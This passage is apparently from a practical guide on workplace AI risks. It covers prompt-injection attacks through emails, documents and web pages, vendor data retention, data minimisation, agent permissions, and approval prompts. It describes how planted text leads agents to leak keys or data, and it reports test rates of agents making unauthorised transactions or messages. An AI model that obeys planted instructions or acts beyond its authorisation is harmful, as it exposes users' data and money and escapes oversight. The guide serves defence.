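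They also tested a complete attack, in which a user asked a group of cooperating agents to summarise emails on a common subject. Many genuine emails were relevant, but one planted email caused the agents to send out the keys that give access to the user's other computers in about 80% of trials. The agents ran on GPT-4o, and a current model might well refuse. The retrieval result should stay valid for longer, because the search takes place before the language model reads anything.

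The number of successful attacks also depends on how many planted emails the assistant retrieves. The estimate of 10 successes from 5,000 attacks assumed that it read every one. If it retrieved only one in ten, the expected number would fall to 1. An attacker who could get nearly all of them retrieved would bring the number back to almost 10.

For some office tasks, though, the planted text doesn't have to rank highly in a search. Employees ask for summaries of this morning's inbox, and an assistant that reads every new message will read the planted one. Chang and colleagues criticise earlier experiments that put the attack in the latest email and told the assistant to read it. That criticism is fair for tests meant to represent a search through a large archive, but the experiments do resemble an inbox summary. The Bunq and Rovo attacks didn't depend on search ranking either, because Bunq's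 customer asked for recent transactions and the Rovo user uploaded the file personally.

### What attackers have put online and sent by email

Researchers planted the instructions in all the attacks described so far. Evidence about other people's use of the technique comes mainly from companies that scan web pages and emails.

The widest search is Google's *AI threats in the wild*, published on 23 April 2026. Google used Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month. It first looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as orders to ignore instructions. Most pages with such phrases were articles or research about the subject. Google therefore used its Gemini model to check whether each suspicious passage fitted the rest of its page, and people reviewed the results.

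Many of the remaining pages held instructions unrelated to theft, such as hidden jokes that changed an assistant's tone, requests that AI systems stay away, and requests to recommend the owner's business over others. Google classed attempts to steal data or destroy files as malicious. That category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the underlying totals. It found only a few attempts at data theft, and its example came from a website owner running an experiment. Other pages contained commands to delete a reader's files, which Google thought unlikely to work.

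The increase therefore shows growing interest but is little evidence of danger to a particular company. The scan also missed most social media and any instructions with unusual wording, and it couldn't cover emails or private documents. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns on the web. It did find the same templates on several sites, which suggests that some people are using shared tools.

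Criminals can now buy programs that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages with planted instructions. In July 2026, Proofpoint, an email security company, reported advertisements for these programs, with prices starting at about $150 a month. *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) adds that Proofpoint documented tests of a PDF containing instructions for an agent to find spreadsheets and send them out. The advertised programs may not work, and Proofpoint described the techniques as experimental.

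Emails provide clearer evidence of criminal intent. In October, the security company Barracuda described a campaign aimed at both employees and their AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reports that the sample email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it past filters that judge a sender's reputation. It had a password-protected attachment, with the password in the message, and opening the attachment would lead to malware or stolen login details. Hidden text could also make the assistant's summary present the email as legitimate or urgent, in case the employee had overlooked it.

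Barracuda also gave the example of an invoice email with hidden text telling the assistant to add a false priority item to its summary, requesting a change to a supplier's payment details. As at Bunq, the attacker relies on a person to complete the attack. An employee who would distrust a stranger's request to change a bank account may be less careful when the company's own assistant lists it among the day's tasks.

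In Barracuda's other office example, a CV contained a hidden instruction for a screening tool to give the candidate 10 out of 10. This harms the employer by distorting its shortlist, though no data leaves the company. The attacker may be an ordinary applicant with no other interest in crime.

Some hidden text targets AI-based email filters rather than assistants. *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*, a product page from the email security company Sublime Security, distinguishes attempts to control an assistant from attempts to make a filter pass a harmful message as safe. The second kind could affect an employee who doesn't use an assistant.

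On 22 October, Sublime observed an invoice fraud campaign aimed at email agents. In *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, Trent (2026) describes invoices for about $88,000, supposedly from a North American cybersecurity company. The senders posed as founders or chief executives of the target companies and usually wrote to the financial controller. They invented earlier replies to make the conversation look established, and offered a 10% discount that would soon expire. The messages also contained instructions in characters invisible to people but readable by an AI system.

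Invisible characters don't prove that an email contains prompt injection. Microsoft (2026) searched emails for such characters and at first matched the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which also use them. After Microsoft adjusted the search, detections rose sharply on 9 February, but these messages were ordinary financial phishing whose senders used the characters to get past filters. Counting emails with hidden characters would therefore overstate how many people are attacking AI assistants.

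### Attempts and confirmed losses

The reports provide evidence about different parts of the path from planted instruction to loss, but none of those in the table confirms that a particular company lost data or money this way.

| Report | Who planted the text | How far it went | Loss to a real victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddy and Gujral on EchoLeak | Researchers | Data left, in a test | None known to Microsoft |
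| Vissers and Van hamme on Bunq | Researchers | The assistant showed a false message | None, a controlled test |
| PromptArmor on Rovo | Researchers | Data left, in a test | None reported |
| Google on web pages | Website owners | The text was online | Not established |
| Mascellino on Barracuda's campaign | Criminals | Emails sent | None reported |
| Trent on Sublime's campaign | Criminals | Emails sent | Not established |

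Some victims may not appear in these reports. But on 5 November, Underhill was still relying on Proofpoint's July research, which had not established that criminals were using these attacks widely.

A successful attack could easily go unrecorded. The user saw a broken image in the EchoLeak attack and a normal-looking chat in the Rovo attack. A company might learn of the leak only if someone checked its network logs for requests to an unfamiliar site and then connected one of them to a document an employee had uploaded.

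With invoice fraud, the company would notice the missing money but might never learn what part the assistant played. If a financial controller paid the $88,000, the forged conversation and the expiring discount would be enough to explain the mistake, so an investigator would probably record an ordinary fraud. The investigator could show that the hidden text mattered only by finding out whether an assistant had summarised the email, what the summary contained and whether the controller relied on it. Few companies are likely to keep records of all three.

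The same campaigns also suggest a less alarming explanation for the lack of confirmed losses. In both, the criminals added planted instructions to a fraud that could succeed without any AI. Hidden text takes almost no effort to add, so its presence doesn't show that the senders expect it to work. They may be testing it while making their money from the familiar fraud. In that case, calling the supplier on a known number would still prevent the payment, whether the false request came from the email or the assistant's summary.

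## Deciding what information to give an AI tool

Information can also leave a company without any attacker. Staff send it out themselves when they paste a contract into a chat window, upload a spreadsheet or let a writing assistant correct an email. Employees have the most control before they send anything, because afterwards the vendor has a copy. Five questions cover most of the decision, and they work best in this order:

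1. Which tool is this, and which account?
2. What is the information?
3. Who may see it?
4. Does the task need it?
5. Would a reduced version do?

Staff should first check which account they are using, because the vendor's terms depend on it. Entering the same paragraph may be fine in one account and a breach of contract in another. If the employer hasn't approved the account for work, staff should enter only information the company would put on its own website.

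### Which tool and which account

An employee with both a paid personal ChatGPT account and a company one can open either in the same browser. The two look similar, but the vendor treats text entered in them differently. The table gives the main terms for three vendors, taken from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and the vendors' pages for business customers.

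| Account | May the vendor train models on chats? | How long does the vendor keep chats? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | The customer decides |
| Gemini, personal | Yes, while the "Keep activity" setting is on | 18 months by default, up to three years for chats a reviewer has read |
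| Gemini app, Google Workspace | Not without the customer's permission | 18 months by default; the customer can choose 3 or 36 |
| Claude, personal | Only if the user allows it | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to five years in training data if the user allows training |
| Claude for Work | The personal training setting doesn't apply | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |

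All three vendors may keep data longer when the law requires it. Anthropic introduced its training setting in 2025, and its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* limits the setting to personal plans.

A vendor that doesn't train its AI on a chat may still store it and let people read it. On personal accounts, OpenAI lets a limited number of staff and contractors read content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. At Google, reviewers read a sample of personal Gemini chats. Google separates a chat from the user's account before an outside reviewer sees it. This hides the employee's identity, but if the employee pasted in a customer's letter, the reviewer can still see the customer's name. Both companies ask people with personal accounts not to enter anything sensitive or confidential that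 they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

Changing the settings helps but leaves some gaps. With Keep activity off, Google still holds personal chats for 72 hours and may still use human reviewers to look for abuse. If the user rates an answer, Google also collects the last 24 hours of chats, including uploaded files, and keeps them with the rating for up to three years. Anthropic keeps the data linked to a rating for five years on both business and personal plans. A thumbs-down on a poor summary of a confidential report can therefore keep the report in storage long after the employee has deleted the chat.

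Business terms vary too. In January 2026, OpenAI listed ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare, but not ChatGPT Business, as versions whose customers control how long it keeps their data. It doesn't train on data from any of the four by default. Google doesn't have people review Workspace content without permission. Anthropic can keep a business chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag the chat as breaking its usage rules, according to the company's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*

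Some large customers had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their text. Since 9 June 2026, those customers have had to accept 30 days of storage to use Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the storage is needed because some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on one forbidden question. By default, no Anthropic staff can read the stored text, but a small group of approved reviewers can open it in certain cases, such as when an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records each access. An employee who was told last year that the vendor keeps nothing may now be wrong if their company has switched models.

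All of this rests on the vendors' own accounts. Google points to independent audits of its practices, but Mike Loukides of O'Reilly Media, which sells technical books and training, doubts that companies can trust promises not to train on their data. *Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports his argument that model makers want data so much that they have bought failing startups to get it. This is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that a vendor has broken a promise. A business contract at least gives the company terms it can enforce.

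Staff may not think of some of these products as AI tools. Zscaler, a security company that filters businesses' internet traffic, reports in its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) that its customers sent 3,615 terabytes of data to the writing assistant Grammarly in 2025 and 2,021 to ChatGPT. Zscaler also warns about AI features inside everyday office software, which are often on by default. An employee may let a grammar checker read a redundancy letter that they would never paste into a chatbot.

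### What can happen to an entry later

Deleting a chat doesn't always delete the files uploaded to it. ChatGPT can save an uploaded file separately, and according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, that file stays until the user deletes it too. A file that an employee adds to a shared project stays until somebody deletes the file or the project, or the company's retention rule removes it.

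A shared link can also take a conversation outside the company. If a colleague forwards it to a supplier, who forwards it again, the original author won't know who has read it. Any page that opens without a login can also appear in search results. Copying the useful paragraphs into an email is usually safer than sharing the whole conversation. Google warns that the creator of a small app built and shared inside Gemini can see any data users share with the app, and that anyone with the public link can view and edit the data saved there.

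Courts can override a vendor's normal deletion schedule. In 2025, during a copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and others, a US court ordered OpenAI to keep users' chats indefinitely, including deleted ones. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, but not Enterprise or Edu. Team was a business product, so the order could cover a company's chats even if it paid for work accounts. The duty ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI was still holding some data from April to September, which it said it would not hand over "at this time". OpenAI was fighting the order and called it an overreach, but the other side could easily have corrected any errors in the dates or the list of products.

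Chats can also become evidence against the person who wrote them. Bradley Heppner, a US executive facing fraud charges, had used Claude to work out a possible defence, and federal agents found about 31 documents recording the chats when they searched Heppner's home. Heppner's lawyers argued that the documents were covered by attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers. The judge rejected this argument in *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), reasoning that Claude isn't a lawyer and that the chats weren't confidential, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to others. The judge also reasoned that any privileged advice Heppner shared with Claude would have lost that protection.

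Rakoff left room for a different outcome when a lawyer tells the client to use the tool. Other US courts have been more protective. Mintz's *Three Courts, No Consensus* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes two rulings that treat AI tools as instruments rather than outsiders. In one, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, the person using AI was preparing the case without a lawyer. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, from another law firm, concludes that courts are so far applying the old rules without widening or narrowing them. Managers still can't know in advance how a court would treat a chat in a company's business account. Until that is clearer, staff should ask the legal team before putting legal advice, or their own account of a dispute, into any AI tool.

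A vendor can also go bankrupt and sell its users' data. Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. In early December it chose a buyer that offered more than $32 million in cash and other value, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The company says that user data will move with the service, except for under-18s' accounts and data. *A Huge Cache of Underage Goon Fodder Is Being Auctioned Off* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the data on offer included chat logs and location information from about 21 million users.

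Forty-two attorneys general objected to the transfer of user data in Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports their argument that the company had promised not to sell the data. *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026) summarises the company's position that its privacy policy already permitted the transfer. In early December, a court hearing on the sale was still to come, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Character.AI isn't an office tool, and a business contract may restrict such a transfer. But the case is a good reason to be careful with the small, free AI services that staff find for one-off jobs, such as turning a PDF into slides, because an employer that has no contract with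 a service has little say over who buys it.

### What the information is and who may see it

The terms of a business account govern how the vendor may use text, but they don't give an employee the right to send it. Suppose a client gives a consultant an unpublished price list under an agreement that only named staff may read it. The data boundary is that list of staff, and the chatbot's vendor isn't on it, however good its terms are. The consultant has to ask the client for permission or work without the tool.

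Information about people needs similar care. A customer who writes to complain expects the company to use the letter to deal with the complaint. The company may well be entitled to use an AI vendor for that, as it uses an email provider, but someone has to check the contract and the law first, and a customer service agent can't do that while handling a complaint. The approval of a tool should therefore state what kinds of information it covers, such as "approved for customer correspondence, but not for medical details", so that staff don't have to guess.

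Information given to an AI tool can also reach colleagues who shouldn't see it. A manager who adds salary figures to a shared project may reveal them to everyone in the project, even if the figures never leave the company.

Passwords are the easiest case to decide. In November 2026, Moore (2026), in *'The risks of AI spread faster'*, covered a report by Dashlane that found workers giving AI tools their logins and even passwords to make their jobs easier. Dashlane sells a password manager, so it benefits from alarm about this, but the practice is risky however common it is. A password in a chat remains in the stored history, and anyone who later reads that history can use it. There is no reduced version of a password that still works, and drafting or analysing text never requires one. (An employee who has already entered one should report it and change it.)

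Some agents can use a login without anyone typing the password. When Gemini operates a remote browser, the data Google collects can include cookies, small files that websites use to recognize a user who has already signed in. Deciding whether to give an agent this access is separate from deciding what to type into it.

### Reducing a customer complaint

Most office tasks need far less information than the document an employee starts with contains. In this invented example, an employee of an appliance shop uses an approved tool to draft a reply to a complaint about an air purifier. The employee has already decided to send a replacement and £30.

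| Field | In the complaint file | What the tool receives |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Margaret Oyelaran | [CUSTOMER] |
| Contact details | Home address, phone number and email | Nothing |
| Order and payment | Order number, last four digits of a bank card | Nothing |
| Product | Model and serial number | "Air purifier" |
| Dates | Delivered 3 November, broke 9 November | "Broke six days after delivery" |
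| Health | The customer's son has asthma | "Needs a replacement urgently" |
| Earlier contact | Names a call-centre worker who was rude | "An earlier phone call went badly" |
| Photo | Cracked casing, with the parcel label in view | "The casing is cracked" |
| Internal note | Staff may offer up to £60 | "Offer £30" |

The employee can now make the request in three sentences. The tool should draft an apology of about 120 words to [CUSTOMER], whose air purifier's casing cracked six days after it arrived. The customer needs a replacement urgently, and an earlier phone call went badly. The letter should offer a new purifier by Friday and £30. The employee adds the name and order number afterwards in the email program.

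The internal note is easy to overlook because it contains no personal data. But the tool could include the £60 limit in a draft that goes straight to the customer, and the task only needs the amount the employee has chosen. The label in the photo is just as easy to miss because the employee is looking at the crack beside it.

Whether to tell the tool about the son's asthma is harder to decide. The letter can be considerate without naming the illness, so "urgently" is enough. If the customer claims that the faulty purifier caused an asthma attack, the shop may face an injury claim, and the complaint should go to whoever handles those before anyone drafts a reply.

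A different task would need different fields. Checking whether the shop has already paid a refund requires the order number, but not the customer's account of what happened. Sorting 500 complaints by cause requires the descriptions of the faults, but no names. The employee should therefore work out what the task needs before deciding what to remove.

The customer may still be identifiable after an employee removes some details. If the letter says the writer is the only vet on a small island, removing the name does very little to hide who they are. Asking the AI tool to remove the personal details doesn't help either, because the vendor receives the full complaint first. The employee has to remove those details before pasting in the complaint, or use a program the company has approved for that purpose.

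### How much sensitive information staff send

In January, Zscaler (2026) announced that the total volume of data its customers sent to AI applications rose by 93% between 2024 and 2025, to 18,033 terabytes. That total includes harmless data, such as emails that someone wanted to make more polite. The 93% figure is widely repeated, and *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026), published in June, described it more narrowly, as growth in uploads of sensitive data.

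A second Zscaler figure relates more directly to sensitive data. Its software checks outgoing text for things like card numbers, medical records and source code, and blocks the transfer if the text breaks the customer's rules. It recorded about 410 million such violations involving ChatGPT, up 99% in a year. Because the software blocked these transfers, the figure counts attempts to send data rather than leaks.

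The total is hard to interpret. Zscaler's data on violations covers June to December 2025, and about 9,000 organisations generated the AI traffic in the report. That averages roughly 45,000 ChatGPT violations per organisation in seven months. Some were surely serious, but a rule that flags any name or nine-digit number would produce many trivial ones. Violations also grew at about the same pace as the total flow of data, so the increase may reflect greater use of AI rather than more careless staff. Zscaler sells the software that does the blocking, so it has an interest in reporting large numbers.

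The O'Reilly survey that Markovic describes relies on opinion. In September 2026, O'Reilly asked 209 security professionals about AI risks, and 49% listed data leaking through commercial AI tools among their main concerns. More than half said co-workers at least occasionally put sensitive data into unapproved tools. Security staff see only the incidents that reach them and have to guess at the rest, so the true share could be higher or lower. O'Reilly sells training, so it too gains if companies decide their staff need more of it.

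The two sources make it fairly clear that staff at many companies try to send sensitive material to AI tools. Neither reports how often a pasted document causes real harm, which is the figure an employer would most like to have.

### Bans and approved tools

Some employers ban AI tools. A ban is easy to understand and takes effect immediately, and it may be the right choice for a service with poor terms or for information that no vendor should have. Zscaler's customers blocked 39% of all AI traffic in 2025, but Grammarly accounted for 44% of what they blocked. They blocked about half of Grammarly's traffic and only around 5% of ChatGPT's, so companies seem to restrict particular tools more often than they ban AI altogether.

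The usual argument against a general ban on AI tools is that employees will use them secretly. An employee who can't open a chatbot on the office computer can photograph a document with a phone and use a personal account instead. The provider's terms for personal accounts then apply, and these may allow the text to be used for training and reviewed by people. The employer has no record of the text and can't delete it. An employee who makes a mistake also can't report it without admitting to breaking the ban.

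The evidence for this argument is weaker than its popularity suggests. Zscaler can't count what staff do on their own phones. In the O'Reilly survey, 17% of respondents at companies with a comprehensive AI policy said the use of unapproved tools was widespread, compared with 35% at companies with a basic policy and a similar share at those with none. Loukides attributes this to staff without guidance turning to whatever gets the job done. But companies that write comprehensive policies probably also have better tools and larger security teams, and the survey compares policies of different quality rather than bans with permission. A fair test would have to measure use on personal devices before and after a ban.

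Approved tools still seem the better choice for ordinary work, mainly because staff without one can easily use an unapproved tool on their phones, and the time it saves on a long document is obvious to them. But approval doesn't make it safe to enter everything. Zscaler found that approved tools account for most business use of AI and most of the data that goes into it, so an employer that pursues only unapproved tools will miss most of the risk. Staff need a tool that can do the job, a short list of what must never go into it, and a quick way to check anything they are unsure about, because many will use their phones instead if an answer takes three weeks.

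## Deciding what an assistant may reach and do

Connecting a mailbox to a chatbot shares every message in it, including future ones, whereas pasting in a letter shares only that letter. The connection usually lasts until somebody removes it.

Most of the risk depends on four choices: which accounts and folders a connector covers, whether it can change things or only read them, whether the assistant keeps a memory, and whether an agent can act without asking. A sensible starting point is the least access that does the job. For example, an assistant that writes a weekly sales summary needs permission to read one folder, but not to edit anything or open the rest of the drive.

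### Files that too many people can open

When an assistant works through an employee's login, file permissions protect confidential files only if the company has set them properly. Old folders may be open to far more people than need them, a problem security staff call oversharing.

Suppose a manager saves a plan to close the Leeds office in a folder that the whole company can open. Nobody finds it for two years because nobody knows to look. Then an employee in Leeds asks the assistant about next year's desk bookings, and it finds the plan and quotes it. The assistant has obeyed every permission, but the plan had stayed private only because it was hard to find, and the assistant made it easy to find.

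The remedy is to change who can open the file. Telling the assistant not to discuss office closures would leave the plan open to the same people, and Rahman and Kim's tests suggest that such instructions give little protection. Whoever owns a folder can check its sharing list, replace "anyone in the company" with named people, and delete files nobody needs. Before connecting an assistant to the company's files, administrators can ask it about salaries, redundancies and pending deals from a test account with ordinary staff permissions, so that they find exposed files before staff do so by accident.

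Narrower sharing also limits what an attack like those on Rovo can leak.

### A confidentiality label that failed

Companies can also label an email "confidential" and set a rule that stops an assistant from using anything with that label. Data loss prevention (DLP) software enforces such rules. In early 2026 this protection failed in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, which summarised labelled emails despite customers' rules against it.

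TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* dates the bug's discovery to 21 January and reports that it affected the Sent and Drafts folders but not the inbox. Microsoft blamed "a code issue" and began rolling out a fix in early February, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Blames Bug For Copilot Exposing Confidential Emails In Summaries*. Microsoft later said it had deployed a configuration update to business customers worldwide, in a statement reprinted in Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*.

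Accounts of the harm differ. *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the AI incidents database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), refers to privacy breaches. Microsoft said that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. That is plausible, because users had written the affected emails themselves. But a company may use the label because a client's contract forbids it to put certain documents through an AI tool. A summary would then breach the contract even if only the email's author read it. TechRadar also presumes that Copilot could read whole conversations in those folders, including messages from other people.

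An employee would have had trouble noticing the fault. In a notice to administrators, Microsoft describes a message that Copilot users see when a company rule has restricted some content. That message presumably wouldn't appear during a fault like this one, because the software wouldn't be applying the rule. Documents that must never reach an assistant are safer in a mailbox or folder that isn't connected to one.

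### Testing for a dangerous combination

Even with correct permissions and working labels, an assistant can be dangerous if it combines access to private data, exposure to outside material and a way to send information out. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, warns against this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). A data thief needs all three, because the outside material delivers the instruction to the assistant, the private data is what the thief wants, and the way out gets it to them.

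Vendors have usually fixed reported attacks by blocking the route through which data left, but they can't do that for a combination of tools they haven't seen. An employee might connect a customer database, a web search tool and a chat channel shared with suppliers, all from different companies. Each may be safe alone, but together they complete the trifecta of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. The employee should check for all three across everything the assistant can use in the same session, and check again after adding a connector. A single mailbox may be enough, since anyone can write to it, it holds private messages, and the assistant may be able to send from it.

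Data can leak in ways that are easy to miss. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a report from May 2026 about Copilot Cowork, a Microsoft agent that could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain pictures from outside websites, so opening an email could leak data, much as in EchoLeak. In July, Ayush Paul showed that a website could get Claude's chat assistant to reveal a user's name, home city and employer. The assistant had these details in its memory of earlier conversations, so memory counts as private data too. Anthropic has since closed that gap. When OpenAI launched an agent in July 2025, it kept memory off to reduce the risk of this kind of theft, according to its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Staff can also turn memory off for jobs that involve reading strangers' text.

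OpenAI now also offers Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that limits the outgoing requests an attacker could use to steal data. Willison approves of it because ordinary software enforces the limit, so an attacker can't get around it by manipulating a model. The mode doesn't stop planted text from distorting an answer. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, said the mode makes some features less useful and suits people at higher risk, such as those who handle especially sensitive data.

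The trifecta test is too loose for risks other than data theft. An agent that can delete files but can't send messages passes the test, even though a planted instruction could make it delete something. The test is also too strict if staff treat it as a ban, because most useful email agents would fail it, even one whose most private information is lunch orders.

Meta's version covers more kinds of damage. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent may have no more than two of these properties in one session:

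- It processes material that an attacker could have written.
- It can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. An agent can sometimes change which of the three it has partway through a job. For example, it could research a question on the open web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

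Because the third property includes any change, the rule also covers deletions and purchases. That makes it too strict for some small jobs. Booking a meeting room in response to a customer's email involves reading an outsider's text, using a private calendar and making a change, so it needs the same supervision as a payment. The rule also doesn't stop an agent that reads only trusted material from deleting the wrong folder by mistake. Meta says the rule doesn't protect against such mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may click through a warning without thinking.

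David C quotes a third principle, from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do, such as fetch a public brochure.

This test is the most precise because it depends on who wrote the text as well as what the agent can do. It is too strict when the agent needs information for a good answer that the recipient isn't allowed to see. For example, a support agent reading a complaint couldn't open the internal repair guide, because the customer has no right to it. The test can also be too loose, because the apparent author isn't always the real one. A colleague's report may contain a paragraph copied from a website, and a criminal who takes over a supplier's account gets the supplier's privileges.

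Staff can use the trifecta as a quick check when they add a connector. Before letting an agent act, they can ask David C's question about each thing it can do: would the company let whoever wrote the text it reads do that?

### An agent in a shared inbox

Suppose a furniture maker receives 200 emails a day at a shared address for orders. It wants an agent to sort them, look up each order and reply. The agent would be able to read outside material, access customer records and send messages, so the company should remove one of these abilities or supervise the agent.

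| What the company removes | What the agent still does | Cost | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside material | Handles messages only from senders on an approved list | New customers wait for a person, and somebody must maintain the list | A criminal writes from a real supplier's account |
| Private data | Sees one message at a time and public product information | It can't answer "where is my order?" | It sends a false or offensive reply in the company's name |
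| The way out | Sorts messages and writes drafts for an employee to send | About 100 minutes a day, at 30 seconds a draft | An employee sends a bad draft unread, or the agent misfiles an urgent message |

To keep private data from the agent, it must be disconnected from the order database and also blocked from searching old messages, because the inbox is full of other customers' names, addresses and complaints. To stop it from sending data out, the send button must be switched off, the agent must not be able to open web addresses it has written itself, and drafts must not load pictures from outside sites.

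Drafting is probably the best choice. The inbox exists to receive messages from strangers, and most replies need order details, so the other two options would make the agent much less useful. The company can reduce the 100 minutes by having the software send each sender a fixed acknowledgement. The model writes none of that text, so an attacker can't use the acknowledgement to leak a customer's address. If employees are too busy to read the drafts, though, the company only appears to supervise the agent and has all three elements again.

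### Limits that the model can't override

An assistant's developer can do more than the furniture maker, because the developer can build limits into the software around the model. David C recommends such limits and points to two papers from 2025.

In one of them, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich divide the work between two models. The first receives the user's request but no outside material, and writes the plan as a short program. The second reads the outside material but has no tools, so it can only return pieces of information such as a date or an address. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from, so it can block the sending of a confidential file to an address found in a stranger's email. An attacker may still get the second model to return a false date, but can't add a step to the plan.

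The other paper, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes several designs for different jobs. In the simplest, the model can only choose from a fixed list of actions. The furniture maker's agent could use this design to sort messages into eight folders, and a planted instruction could at worst send a message to the wrong folder. In another design, the agent makes its plan before it reads any outside material, so the material can't change which steps the agent takes, although it can still affect what the agent writes in one of them.

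These designs make an agent less flexible. An employee can't ask such an agent to "do whatever the client's email says", because the software is built to prevent that. Willison adds that the designs don't help people who combine tools themselves, because a developer has to build the designs into the software. Staff choosing a product can still ask the vendor which actions the software will block once the assistant has read outside email, even if the model requests them. If the vendor answers only that its model recognises attacks, the product has no such limit.

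### Why people approve almost everything

When an agent needs all three elements, the usual safeguard is an approval prompt. The best figures on how people respond to these prompts come from Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports 97%.

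Most requests are safe and even a careful person would approve them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

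The testers had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so people may be more careful with their own files. But the stakes were just as low at the start of the session, so repetition seems a more likely reason that the testers got worse as it went on. Among users of the real product, 62% had at some point avoided prompts by switching off permission checks or choosing "don't ask again" for typed system commands.

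The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to take individual actions. They may have rejected many plans because of taste rather than safety. Still, the difference suggests that people read approval prompts when these are infrequent and concern decisions they understand.

### What a useful prompt contains

A purchasing clerk needs details to check before approving an action, and an approval prompt such as "Allow the assistant to use Outlook?" gives none. For an email, a useful prompt shows every recipient's full address, marks those outside the company, and includes the complete text and any attachments. For a payment, it shows the amount and the destination account. In both cases, it also shows whether anyone can undo the action.

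The software should take these details from the action it is about to carry out. If the model writes the description, an attacker who has fooled it can make that description misleading. Anthropic takes a similar precaution in auto mode, which can replace approval prompts. Its check on actions doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't lead it to a bad decision.

An assistant should ask for approval before it makes a payment, messages someone outside the company, deletes something or changes who can open a file, because these actions are hard to undo or send information out of the company. Searching an approved folder or saving a draft usually doesn't need approval. An employee who sees 40 approval requests a day should ask an administrator to remove permissions the assistant doesn't need, or to approve one narrow, harmless action in advance. Choosing "always allow" for sending email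 stops the interruptions but also removes the protection. Employees should refuse any approval request that has no clear connection to what they asked the assistant to do.

### Automatic checks and models that ask

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so human review of that quality adds almost nothing. Having a tester review every command as well would have raised the total to 943.

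Anthropic sells the product, and the result applies to coding. The check did worse in an earlier test, described in Anthropic's engineering post, where it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. Willison accepts that automatic checks are better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the commands in the later experiment still got through, and wants more independent evidence. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

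This matters outside programming because Anthropic announced in October that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Employees may see fewer approval prompts without having changed a setting. This is probably better for routine work, but a company that relied on a person seeing each payment should check that someone still sees them all.

OpenAI instead trains its models to decide when to ask for the user's approval, following written instructions called a confirmation policy. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the GPT-5.6 models scored 0.98 to 1.00 on asking before financial transactions and 0.93 to 0.94 on a general test of confirmations. The September card for GPT-6 Astra includes a harder test, which measures how often each model does something harmful or unauthorised in realistic office software, given ambiguous instructions and confusingly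 similar files.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

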